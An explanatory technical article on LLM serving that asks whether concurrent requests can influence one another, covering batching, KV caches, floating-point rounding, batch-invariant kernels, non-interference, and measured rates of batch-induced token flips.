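# Can concurrent requests to a language model influence one another? Batching, nondeterminism and shared hardware

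## How one computation serves many requests

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Companies that offer such a model as a service run it on accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once, most often graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU serving one user at a time would be mostly idle, so the serving software combines many users' requests into one computation. Public endpoints combine strangers' requests in this way, according to *LLMVisor* (2026), a proposal for working out how much GPU time each customer has used.

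When people share a server, one person's request might change another person's answer, reveal something about what the other person asked, or only slow the other person down. The engineering behind each effect is different, but it all starts with what the server does when a prompt arrives.

A request is one prompt together with the response the model generates for it. Requests are concurrent when they run at the same time. An instance is one running conversation or agent, which the server handles as a series of requests. Many instances can use one copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. These weights stay constant while the model serves users, so concurrent requests cannot influence one another by changing what the model has learned.

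### From a prompt to the next token

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. One run of the input through all the model's layers is a forward pass, and it yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns the logits z into probabilities with

p(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_m exp(z_m / T)

where T is the temperature. At a high temperature unlikely tokens get a real chance. As T falls towards 0 the probability piles up on the token with the highest logit, and at temperature 0 the software simply takes that token, which is greedy decoding. In principle this removes all chance from the choice, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from an AI company, explains. That makes temperature 0 the natural setting in which to look for outside influence: if the same prompt gets two different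 answers, the logits must have differed.

The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one, until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. Each new token depends on all earlier ones through attention, the one operation in the model that combines information from different positions in a text. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, the paper that introduced the open-source serving engine vLLM, set it out as follows. From the vector x_i at position i the layer computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, each by multiplying x_i with a weight matrix. It compares the query with the keys at positions 1 to i, which gives weights a_ij that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values:

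o_i = Σ_(j≤i) a_ij v_j, with a_ij proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives. The server therefore keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of computing them again at every step.

With a KV cache, the model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel, fills the cache and produces the first output token. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Each decode pass processes only the newest token and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from the cache. Decode takes most of the time. In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) ran a small model, OPT-2.7B, on requests with 161 input and 338 output tokens, and prefill took less than 5% of the total time at every batch size they tried.

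The cache is large. For the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B, Kwon and colleagues calculate about 800 KB per token (2 vectors × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes), or up to 1.6 GB for a request of 2,048 tokens. Newer designs store less per token but accept far longer texts. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives figures for LLaMA-3 8B of 16 GB for the weights and 17.2 GB for the cache of one 128,000-token text.

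### Why servers batch

A GPU has many small processors (NVIDIA calls them streaming multiprocessors, but here they are called cores), a modest amount of fast memory on the chip, and a large main memory beside it. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* says that the A100, a common model, has 108 cores, a 40 MB on-chip cache (the L2 cache) that all the cores share, and 80 GB of main memory that delivers up to 2,039 GB per second. Data travel from main memory to the cores through the L2 cache.

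The cores can calculate much faster than main memory can supply data. A weight matrix of 4096 by 4096 numbers in 16-bit format holds 16.8 million weights of 2 bytes each, about 33.5 MB. To apply it to one token of one request, the GPU fetches all 33.5 MB and does one multiplication and one addition per weight, which is about 33.5 million operations, or one per byte. The matrix alone would fit in the L2 cache, but a model has hundreds of matrices, and the others have replaced it there by the next pass.

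If 64 requests each have a token waiting, the GPU can fetch the matrix once and apply it to all 64. The operations go up 64-fold and the bytes hardly at all, so the ratio rises to about 64 per byte. This ratio is the arithmetic intensity. Sarge and Andersch, in *Tensor Core Performance*, a set of NVIDIA slides, use this same layer as their example and also count the inputs and outputs that have to move. For N requests they get

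4096 N / (4096 + 2N) operations per byte

which comes to just under 1 for a single request and about 62 for 64 requests. The A100, by their figures, can do 312 trillion operations a second while it reads 1.555 trillion bytes, so it needs about 201 operations per byte before arithmetic becomes the limit. (They assume slower memory than the 80 GB card has; with the faster memory the threshold is about 153.)

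The fetch takes about 22 microseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.1 microseconds for one request and about 7 for 64, and it can overlap with the fetch, so 64 requests take almost exactly as long as one. By the formula, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetch at about 223 requests. NVIDIA suggests batch sizes above 128 as a rough guideline.

The same reasoning gives a floor for a whole model. A decode step for a single request has to read every weight plus that request's KV cache, so it cannot take less than

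(bytes of weights + bytes of KV cache) / memory bandwidth

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) states this bound and puts the weights of typical models with 7 to 8 billion parameters at 14.5 to 16.1 GB. Reading 16.1 GB at 2,039 GB per second takes 7.9 milliseconds per token, not counting the cache, so a single user could never get more than about 127 tokens a second. The arithmetic units would be nearly idle throughout.

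Batching greatly increases total output, but by less than the increase in batch size. On an H100, a newer NVIDIA GPU, Recasens and colleagues raised the output of OPT-2.7B from 225 tokens a second at batch size 1 to 7,607 at batch size 256. That is an increase of about 34 times, compared with 256 times under perfect scaling. Each of the 256 requests received about 30 tokens a second, far fewer than the 225 it would have received alone. Running time stayed nearly flat up to 32 requests and then grew with the batch size.

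They attribute this to attention. All requests use the same weights, but each has its own KV cache, so fetching one request's cache doesn't help process another. *PAPI* (2025), a hardware proposal, also reports that the arithmetic intensity of the weight multiplications rises with batch size while that of attention does not, in this case for a larger model, OPT-30B, on an A100. The two papers disagree about whether the weight multiplications ever become limited by arithmetic. *PAPI* reports that they do above 32 requests, while Recasens and colleagues found them limited by memory at every batch size. Some of the disagreement is probably due to counting requests rather than tokens. The *PAPI* test processed 8 tokens per request in each pass (the system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together), so 32 requests meant 256 tokens, which is close to the threshold calculated above.

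### Requests that come and go

The batch is the set of requests that the server computes together in one forward pass. The simplest way to form one is to collect some requests, run them until all have finished, and then start the next group. This wastes a lot of capacity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which one response needs 500 tokens and another needs 10, so the shorter one's place in the batch stays empty for 490 steps.

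The remedy is continuous batching, which the serving system Orca introduced in 2022. After every step, the scheduler removes finished requests from the batch, frees their cache memory, and adds waiting requests. All modern serving systems work this way, according to *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026).

Suppose request A is there at the start and needs four tokens, B arrives during step 1 and needs two, and C arrives during step 2 and needs three.

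| Step | Batch | What the pass computes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A's prompt and first token | B joins |
| 2 | A, B | A's second token; B's prompt and first token | C joins |
| 3 | A, B, C | A's third token; B's second and last; C's prompt and first token | B leaves |
| 4 | A, C | A's fourth and last token; C's second | A leaves, C goes on |

A's four tokens came from four different batches. The user who sent A did not choose these batches and could not find out about them. If B had arrived a few milliseconds later, A would have run alone for two steps.

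The table simplifies prefill. C's prompt might be thousands of tokens long, and processing it all in one pass would delay A and B. Many engines therefore split long prompts into chunks and process one chunk per step, alongside the decoding of other requests. The batch then varies both in how many requests it holds and in how many tokens each request contributes.

Memory limits how many requests a server can process at once. On a 40 GB A100 serving a 13-billion-parameter model, Kwon and colleagues attributed about 65% of memory to weights and close to 30% to KV caches. The caches therefore get about 12 GB, enough for about seven full-length requests. Earlier systems reserved space for each request's maximum length in advance, and in tests by Kwon and colleagues only 20.4% to 38.2% of the reserved space held real data. Their own engine divides the cache into small blocks, assigns them as a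 text grows, and records in a table which blocks belong to which request. Different users' blocks are therefore mixed together in one memory, and the table keeps them separate. The design also lets two requests deliberately share a block, for example when both begin with the same text (prefix caching).

### What one row contains of another

None of this mixing need affect anyone's answer, and the reason is a plain fact about matrix multiplication. Stack the vectors of all tokens in the pass into a matrix X, one row per token. A request in decode supplies one row, and a request in prefill supplies as many rows as it has prompt tokens in that pass. The layer computes

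Y = XW

with W the weight matrix. Row by row this says y_i = x_i W, and for a single entry

y_ik = Σ_m x_im W_mk

The right-hand side holds numbers from row i of X and numbers from W. It holds nothing from any other row j.

In a small example, W has the rows (1, 0) and (3, 1), and request A contributes the row (1, 2). A's result is (1·1 + 2·3, 1·0 + 2·1) = (7, 2). If request B contributes (5, 0), its result is (5, 0). If B contributes (−4, 9) instead, its result is (23, 9). A's result is (7, 2) in both cases, and also when B is absent. The two requests share only W, which the GPU fetches once for both.

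The rest of the model must also keep requests separate. Most of it does so trivially, because the other operations outside attention also act on each position by itself, in the form y_i = f(x_i). Language models normalise each row on its own, for example. Batch normalisation, which is used in image models, rescales each value by a mean and a spread taken over the whole batch. If a language model used it this way while serving, every answer would depend on the other inputs in the batch.

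Attention does combine rows, but only rows of the same request. The sum over j in the formula for o_i runs over earlier positions in the same text, and the attention program looks up their keys and values through that request's entries in the block table, so A's query is never compared with B's keys. Attention also gains little from batching because the requests have no common data to reuse.

The argument then carries through the layers. If every row entering a layer depends only on its own request, every row leaving it does too, and so, at the end, do the logits. Under greedy decoding the next token follows from the logits and goes back in as the next input. The complete response is therefore a function of the prompt and the weights. (At higher temperatures the same holds if each request has its own random numbers.)

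This independence between requests depends on two conditions. The first is exact arithmetic. GPUs round, and a different batch can change the order in which they add the same numbers, which can change the rounded result. The second is that every operation in the model keeps the rows separate. Some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, don't meet this condition when tokens have to compete for limited places. A server must also keep its block table free of mistakes, but that is a software requirement, not a mathematical one.

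### Non-interference

Computer security calls this ideal non-interference. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it in 1982 for systems shared by people with different security clearances. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory began, one domain does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs the second later receives.

For a model server, let r be everything that one user sends, R everything that all other users send, and O(r, R) what the first user gets back. Non-interference holds if

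O(r, R) = O(r, R′) for every r, R and R′

This means that replacing or removing the other users' requests would not change the first user's output. If O is the text of the response, the batched computation meets this condition in exact arithmetic, by the argument about rows.

The definition allows no difference at all, however small or useless. A server violates it if an answer changes by a word whenever the batch is large, even if nobody reads anybody else's messages. Such a change looks random to the user because, as Thinking Machines points out, the user doesn't control other people's requests. A violation proves that something passed between requests, but not how much.

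Whether a server satisfies non-interference also depends on what O includes. If O includes the time each token arrives, hardly any shared server satisfies it. The table of four steps suggests this, because step 3 involves more work with B and C in the batch than A alone would need.

### Kinds of influence and degrees of sharing

Requests can influence one another in three senses. Influence on the output means that another request changes the logits or text a request receives. Influence on what someone can learn means that an observer finds out something about another request, such as its content, length or existence. Influence on timing means that a request runs faster or slower because of another. One kind can lead to another, since an observer may learn something from a delay if it varies with what the other person sent. But an answer can change without revealing anything to anyone, and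 most delays are only a nuisance.

How closely two requests share the equipment matters just as much.

| Degree of sharing | What the requests have in common |
|---|---|
| Same forward pass | The matrices of one computation, and the time it takes |
| Same serving engine | The queue, the scheduler, the weights and the memory for KV caches |
| Same accelerator | The cores, the L2 cache, the main memory and its bandwidth |
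| Same machine | The host's processors and memory, the links between chips, the power supply |

Requests in the same forward pass normally share everything further down the table as well. The reverse does not hold. Two programs on one GPU can compete for its L2 cache without any row of one coming near a row of the other, and requests in one engine may never meet in a batch. Evidence that something passes at one level is thus weak evidence about the other levels. (Large models spread over several GPUs, in which case "accelerator" stands for any of them.)

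Concurrent requests can affect one another's timing at every level, and this is the easiest kind of influence to measure. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured it in the forward pass by adding requests with contexts of 128,000 tokens to the batch of a request with a context of 10,000. The short request took 8.01 milliseconds per output token alone, 11.08 with one long request in the batch, and 14.39 with two. The two increases are nearly equal, about 3.1 and 3.3 milliseconds, as one would expect if each long request adds its own KV cache to the data that the GPU must read before any request in the batch gets its next token.

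Sharing an engine can delay a request much more than that, because requests wait in a queue. In an embedding service, which turns texts into vectors for search, Chang and colleagues measured 5.6 milliseconds for a short query on its own and 200 milliseconds when long documents were ahead of it in the queue. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) reports that a client with modest demands waited up to 60 times longer for its first token when it shared an engine with a demanding client than it would have on separate hardware, and traces the delays to the scheduler and the shared KV cache. The separate hardware was emulated using performance models, so the factor of 60 is less reliable than a direct comparison would be.

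Recasens and colleagues ran several copies of a model side by side on one GPU. For OPT-1.3B, total output was 33.7% higher than with a single copy that had all the memory, because one copy could use the cores while another waited for data. For OPT-2.7B, the gain was only 7.49%. The copies have to share the GPU's fixed memory bandwidth.

Chang and colleagues ran eight coding agents' sandboxes, the closed environments in which agents execute commands, on 128 processor cores. The task took 54 seconds on average when each sandbox had 16 cores to itself, and 66 seconds when all eight shared the 128 cores. The total computing power was the same, so sharing caused the 12-second difference, but the experiment did not show whether the delay came from the scheduler, the processor caches or the memory.

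## Why batch size changes the numbers

The argument about separate rows relied on exact arithmetic, but GPUs use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, where 3450 is written as 3.45 × 10³. After each addition, the hardware rounds the result to fit, and the rounding error depends on the order in which it adds the numbers.

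### Rounding and grouping

Suppose the hardware keeps three significant decimal digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them in order, it first gets 1004, which needs four digits, so it rounds to 1000. The other two 4s are lost the same way, and the total is 1000. If it instead adds each half of the list separately, the first half again gives 1000, but the second gives 8. Adding those gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. The exact answer is 1012, so both totals are wrong, but the second is as close as three digits allow.

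Floating-point addition is commutative (a + b equals b + a) but not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is 0, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

Language models often store their numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. GPUs usually keep the running total of a long sum in a 32-bit format with about seven decimal digits and round to BF16 at the end. Adding the terms in different groups changes the last digits of the running total, but the final rounding usually removes the difference. If the total is close to the boundary between two BF16 numbers, though, the change can make it round to the other one, which is 0.4% to 0.8% away. A layer produces thousands of numbers for each token, so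 some are likely to be near a boundary, and the next layer then starts from slightly different inputs.

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms. Adding 4,096 terms one after another takes 4,095 steps, each of which has to wait for the one before. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pairs in pairs, takes 12 rounds, because the additions within a round can happen at the same time. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) represents every such plan as a tree. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on an accelerator, and two kernels return the same bits from the same inputs if their trees are equivalent. Whether concurrent requests can affect one another's results this way therefore depends on what determines the tree.

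### The common explanation, and the correction

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and they finish in no fixed order. A common explanation for varying answers is that the GPU adds numbers in whatever order the threads finish. Thinking Machines calls this the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis.

With an atomic add, each core adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as that result is ready. The hardware guarantees that every partial result is included, but not the order in which they are added. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran a matrix multiplication of this kind 50 times on the same inputs. In 15 of 18 combinations of GPU and matrix shape, they got 50 different results. When the kernel instead stored the partial sums and added them in a fixed order, all 50 runs gave the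 same result, and the kernel was slightly faster.

Since atomic adds help so little, kernels for serving models rarely use them. In September 2025 Thinking Machines pointed out that a typical forward pass contains none. Gond, Kamath and colleagues agree in their 2026 paper on *LLM-42*, a system for reproducible serving, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on generating kernels, calls atomic adds uncommon. To support the point, Thinking Machines multiplied the same two random 2048 by 2048 BF16 matrices 1,000 times and got the same bits every time, even though the threads ran concurrently and the arithmetic involved rounding.

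This property, called run-to-run determinism, means that computing the same complete batch twice on the same system gives bitwise identical results. NVIDIA places it between a weaker level, at which a sum can vary slightly with each run, and a stronger one, at which different GPUs also give identical results. The documentation of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library, guaranteed run-to-run determinism for GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores, according to a passage that a user quoted in the developer-forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility*, however, says that Intel's matrix routines can give slightly different results from run to run unless the programmer turns on a special mode.

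The second test by Thinking Machines changed the batch size. It used one matrix with 2,048 rows of 4,096 numbers and another that was 4,096 by 4,096. The script multiplied the first row of the first matrix by the second matrix, then multiplied the whole first matrix by the second and kept the first row of the result. The two answers are mathematically the same, but in the test they differed by up to 1,669.25. Running the script again gives the same difference.

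This test proves that the effect exists, but it gives little indication of the effect's size in a language model because its inputs are extreme. Both matrices hold evenly spaced numbers from −1000 to 1000, so the first row contains only numbers between −1000 and −999, while each column of the second matrix runs from about −1000 to about 1000. When the products are added in sequence, the running total climbs to about a billion before later products cancel most of it, leaving final sums of at most about 1.7 million. Near a billion, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 64 apart, so rounding can change the result of a single addition by up to 32.

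Cooper and colleagues did a similar comparison with random inputs and six matrix shapes from real models, on three types of GPU. With cuBLAS in 32-bit arithmetic, the first row differed from its single-request result at 11 of 12 batch sizes between 1 and 64, for every shape and every GPU. (The twelfth was probably batch size 1 itself.)

The kernels behave predictably, but the order in which they add numbers depends on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. This can change the generated text. Thinking Machines generated 1,000 greedy completions of one prompt and got 80 different answers. The effect isn't limited to GPUs, because servers that run on ordinary processors or Google's TPUs also vary their batch sizes.

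### The operations that add

Many operations in a forward pass process each number separately. Thinking Machines examines the three that add numbers together: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

RMSNorm keeps the numbers in a row at a steady scale. It divides the row by the square root of its mean square and multiplies by learned weights w:

x_k · w_k / √(mean of x_m² over the row)

If there are at least as many rows as cores, the kernel can give each core complete rows and process every row the same way, regardless of the number of rows. With only a few rows, that would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each row among several cores and then combines their partial sums.

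*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a scheduler for reproducible serving, uses two cores and a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, to show how batch size can change the order of addition. When the row is alone, each core adds half of it, and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four rows, each core takes whole rows and computes a + b + c + d from left to right. If the numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4 and the hardware rounds each result to three significant digits, the row sums to 1010 alone and to 1000 in the batch.

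Matrix multiplication has the same problem on a larger scale. The kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a core, which computes all the sums in it. With tiles of 128 by 128, a batch of up to 128 tokens and a weight matrix with 4,096 columns produce only 32 tiles, for a GPU that may have 108 cores. Split-K uses more cores by splitting each sum into parts, which a final step adds together. Three parts per sum would make 96 pieces of work. A batch of 512 tokens would produce 128 tiles, enough to occupy every core without splitting any sum.

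On five of six shapes, Cooper and colleagues found split-K 1.9 to 5.6 times as fast as no split, a gain too large to give up on a server. But the number of parts also changes the result. When they cut the sums into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, they got five different outputs for each of the six shapes. Tile size mattered less. On a single GPU, 72 combinations of tile dimensions and split factor gave only four distinct outputs. A tile's height and width determine which sums a core computes together, but in their kernel they don't change the order of additions within a sum. The number of parts does change that order, and so can the tile's depth (the number of terms the core handles at a time) if it moves the cuts.

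The batch size also affects which instructions the kernel uses. Tensor cores are units that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. In the tensor-core model that Yang and colleagues use, which agreed with all their measurements, one instruction adds a fixed number of products to the running total and rounds once. If it takes 16 products at a time, a sum of 4,096 terms is rounded 256 times. Ordinary arithmetic units round after every term, so they would round the same sum 4,096 times. Large tensor-core instructions waste most of their work on a small batch, and at batch size 1 the fastest kernels usually avoid tensor cores, according to Thinking Machines. A request that is alone on the server can therefore go through different arithmetic from one that is batched with others.

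NVIDIA has not fully published how its hardware rounds inside an instruction. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) used a theorem prover to find test inputs that reveal the hardware's behavior, and determined that the order of the terms within one accumulation makes no difference. *Hawkeye* (2026), a reconstruction of NVIDIA's Ampere tensor cores, found that they add in groups and cut off digits when they align numbers of different sizes. Software can't change this behavior, but it can choose the instructions and their order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that a different batch size leads to a different choice of kernel, tile size and split factor. The rules cuBLAS uses to make this choice are not public.

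Attention sums over the numbers in each vector when it compares a query with a key, and over the positions in the text when it averages the values. In decode each request has only one new query, so a small batch again leaves cores idle. To use them, split-KV divides the stored keys and values among several cores. With 1,000 positions and four splits, each core averages 250 positions, and a last step combines the four results. Split-KV usually uses as many splits as it takes to fill the GPU, so each request gets fewer splits when the batch is larger. *God Does Not Play Dice* found attention code that computes the number of splits directly from the batch size.

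The lengths of the other texts in a batch can matter as well as their number. The *Vosti* paper (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026), which describes a formally verified serving engine, traced some differences in two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, to a kernel called FlashAttention 3. Some models limit certain layers to a window of recent tokens. The kernel uses an upper limit on text length for the whole batch to decide whether to enforce the window, and this decision affects its tiling. One long text in the batch can therefore change the arithmetic for a short one.

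The result of attention also depends on how the engine splits up the request itself. If an engine processes a prompt in chunks, later chunks attend to keys already in the cache as well as to their own, and some kernels sum over the two groups separately. In an example from Thinking Machines with blocks of 32 positions, 80 cached keys take three blocks, the last only half full, and 48 fresh keys take two, which gives five partial sums. If all 128 keys were fresh, there would be four. Prefix caching can have the same effect because it determines how much of a prompt is already in the cache when the request arrives.

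Qin and colleagues tested both cases with Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM's default settings. They compared all the logits for the next token and counted a match only if every bit agreed. When they processed the same prompts in chunks of different sizes, 49 of 90 comparisons matched. When they compared a prompt computed from scratch with the same prompt computed from a cached beginning, 3 of 14 matched.

### Three kinds of sameness

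A kernel can produce identical results every time it runs on the same batch and still give a request different bits in a different batch. Run-to-run determinism is therefore not enough, and Zhao and colleagues define two stronger properties for a kernel F_n that processes a batch X = (x_1, …, x_n). Each x_i is one request's input, including details such as the length of its stored text.

The kernel is batch-invariant if

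x_i = x′_j implies F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j for all n, m, i and j

In words, the same input gets the same output in any batch, of any size, in any place. The kernel is position-invariant if

F_n(PX) = P F_n(X)

for every permutation matrix P, which is a matrix that only reorders the batch. Reordering the inputs then reorders the outputs and does nothing else. The size n is the same on both sides, so the kernel may still use a different order of addition for every batch size. The table gives their classification of common kernels.

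| Operation | Batch-invariant | Position-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, RMSNorm, softmax | No | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication | No | Yes |
| Attention with split-KV | No | No |
| Attention without split-KV | Yes | Yes |
| Adding results across GPUs in a ring | No | No |
| Adding results across GPUs in a fixed tree | Yes | Yes |

The last two lines cover models split across several GPUs, which have to add up their partial results. In the ring method, the order of addition depends on a number's position in the data. The entry for attention without split-KV is probably too favourable for models with attention windows, given what Qin and colleagues found about long neighbouring requests.

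Not every matrix multiplication is position-invariant either. Thinking Machines gives the example of stream-K, a method that balances the load by splitting the sums differently for different tiles. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), a study of text classifiers, claims that moving a text to another place in the batch changes the order of addition even in ordinary linear layers. It reports that the logits moved by about 10⁻⁵ for GPT-2 and 10⁻⁶ for BERT, two older and smaller models, and that this never changed a classification. Zhao, Gond and their colleagues, however, classify standard matrix multiplication as position-invariant. The findings may conflict because the library picked different kernels in each case, so position invariance is better checked on a given system than assumed.

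### Whether the words matter

Other people's requests change the order in which the server adds up a user's numbers. This need not mean that their words have any effect. If a kernel picks its order of addition only from shapes, the result for one row is

y_i = G_s(x_i, W)

where W is the weight matrix and s stands for the shape of the work: how many tokens are in the pass, how long the texts are, and where the row is in the batch. The other rows' numbers appear nowhere in the formula. Request B could send different numbers of the same shape, and request A would still get the same bits. If B left, the shape would change, and A's last digits might change with it.

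Gond and colleagues argue that a token's result varies because of how the kernel performs that token's own sums, not because of its neighbours' values. Zhao and colleagues rely on the same idea and tested it on a small scale. Their scheduler computes each prompt by itself, pads every decode batch to one fixed size, and turns off split-KV during decode. They ran 32 prompts on three large models, first each prompt alone and then all together. Every token and its probability matched exactly, although each prompt had 31 real neighbours in one run and only padding in the other. This is what the argument predicts, though the test covered at most eight tokens per prompt.

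Position invariance does not guarantee that requests in a batch leave one another unaffected. Batch normalisation mixes the rows, yet it is position-invariant in exact arithmetic because shuffling the inputs only shuffles the outputs. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume separately that the values of different requests do not mix. Some mixture-of-experts models break that assumption, as do some schemes that compress numbers with one scale factor for the whole batch.

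Even for an ordinary matrix multiplication, one has to trust that the compiled program keeps the rows separate. Qin and colleagues used an automated solver to prove that, in their own matrix kernel, a row's result depends only on that row and the weights. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. Their proof for attention also assumes that certain values are finite, which the engine doesn't check while it runs. A mask that multiplies unwanted values by zero fails if one of them is infinite, because zero times infinity is not zero in floating-point arithmetic. Neither proof covers cuBLAS, whose code is closed.

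The choice of kernel may also depend on more than shape. Some systems use an autotuner, which times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same search three times on one A100, the choice changed for one of nine shapes because two versions were almost equally fast. This timing noise doesn't depend on the content of any request, but it means that equal shapes don't guarantee bitwise identical results unless the system keeps its first choice. Even then, a kernel with atomic adds would break the guarantee.

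A subtler difficulty is that the shape itself depends partly on the words. A question that calls for a long answer stays in the batch for more steps than one that calls for a short answer. Prefix caching makes a more specific connection, because a prompt finds its beginning in the cache only if an earlier request began with the same tokens. Other people's words can thus affect a user's arithmetic, but only by way of lengths, arrival times and cache hits. In the notation of non-interference, where R and R′ are two versions of everything the other users send, the argument gives

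O(r, R) = O(r, R′) whenever R and R′ lead to the same shapes at every step

On ordinary servers, batching a request with others can change its logits. Qin and colleagues ran 32 prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, first alone and then in batches of 2, 4 and 8. With default settings, the batched logits matched the solo logits bit for bit in 177 of 296 comparisons with vLLM and 156 of 296 with SGLang.

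## How often outputs change

Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and got 80 different answers. The prompt asked about the physicist Richard Feynman, and each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The most common answer appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. By then they had given Feynman's date of birth and were about to name his birthplace. They diverged at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is in New York City. Further splits in the remaining 897 tokens brought the number of different completions to 80. When Thinking Machines switched to kernels whose order of addition doesn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were the same.

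The count of 80 versions is hard to generalise from because it depends on the length of the text. Cutting the completions off at token 103 instead of 102 would have raised the number of versions from one to two. A rate per token is easier to compare between models. The test also used a single prompt, and the essay doesn't report how large the batches were.

### Flips per token

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often batching changed the tokens chosen by five open-weight models, using BF16 and greedy decoding. They compared each answer generated in a batch with a reference answer from batch-invariant arithmetic. They counted token flips, which are positions where the chosen token differs between the two runs even though the preceding text is the same.

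That last condition matters because once one completion contains "Queens" and another "New York City", the model is continuing two different texts and would often choose different words even with exact arithmetic. Suppose two 300-token answers agree for 100 tokens and differ at every position after that. Comparing them position by position gives 200 differences in 300 tokens, or 67%, although the batch directly changed only one token. Chu and colleagues stop counting at the first difference, so this pair would contribute one flip in 101 positions.

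They used three standard sets of problems: MATH500 (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school-level word problems) and HumanEval (programming).

| Problems | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.48% | 0.36% | 0.47% | 0.67% | 1.16% |
| GSM8K | 0.32% | 0.45% | 0.61% | 0.86% | 1.02% |
| HumanEval | 0.51% | 0.59% | 0.84% | 1.27% | 1.09% |

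These per-token rates are low, but they add up over a long answer. If a flip were equally likely at every position, an answer of n tokens would contain no flips with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the flip rate. At a rate of 0.48%, that probability is 62% for an answer of 100 tokens, 50% for 144 tokens, and less than 1% for 1,000 tokens. The actual risk varies much more from position to position. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then eight diverged from the rest at the same position.

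Most of these measurements used batches containing copies of a single prompt. This isolates the effect of batch size, but in real use the requests in a batch have different prompts. Chu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with mixed MATH500 prompts and got a rate of 0.53%, close to the 0.48% for copies. This agrees with the argument that the text of other requests affects an output only through the shape of the computation, though the test covered only one model and one kind of prompt.

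### Near-ties

A small change in the logits can alter a greedy choice only if the top two tokens have nearly equal logits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how close they have to be in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*. If g is the gap between the two highest logits and δ is the change that batching makes to that gap, the leading token loses its place when g + δ < 0, meaning that batching reduces the gap by more than g.

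One experiment ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on fixed passages of text using a 16-bit number format called float16. In prefill, the model computes a prediction at every position of a passage. The passage stays the same whatever the model predicts, so one flip, or changed prediction, can't cause another, and every position can be included in the count. The experiment ran each passage alone, alone again as a control, and then in a batch of 32.

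Batching changed 62 of 32,640 predictions, or 0.19%. The control changed none, so run-to-run variation can't explain the changes. All 62 were among the 1,405 positions where the gap between the top two tokens was below 0.05, so 4.4% of those positions changed. A gap of 0.05 means that the leading token is about 5% more likely than the runner-up, for example 40% against 38%.

Controls matter because ordinary mistakes can look like hardware effects. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so runs on different days start from different prompts. In their tests, this alone produced apparent differences between GPUs of up to 37.6%.

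The limit of 0.05 applies to one model and one number format. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated the prefill test in three formats on another GPU model, they found no flips in 32-bit arithmetic, 45 in float16 and 320 in BF16. BF16 has three fewer significant binary digits than float16, so neighbouring values are eight times as far apart. The smallest change they saw in the gap was 0.0078 in float16 and 0.0625 in BF16. Changes eight times as large can flip roughly eight times as many near-ties, which fits the sevenfold increase in flips.

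They also fine-tuned a version of the same small model on GSM8K in the ordinary way and compared its complete answers to 256 questions, run in BF16 first one at a time and then in batches of 32. The two answers differed somewhere in 53.8% of cases. The gap at the flips had a median of 0.125 and reached 0.5, ten times the limit from the first test. There were 197 flips in about 30,000 steps, or 0.65%. If flips at this rate were scattered at random over answers averaging 119 tokens, they would change about 54% of the answers, almost exactly the share observed.

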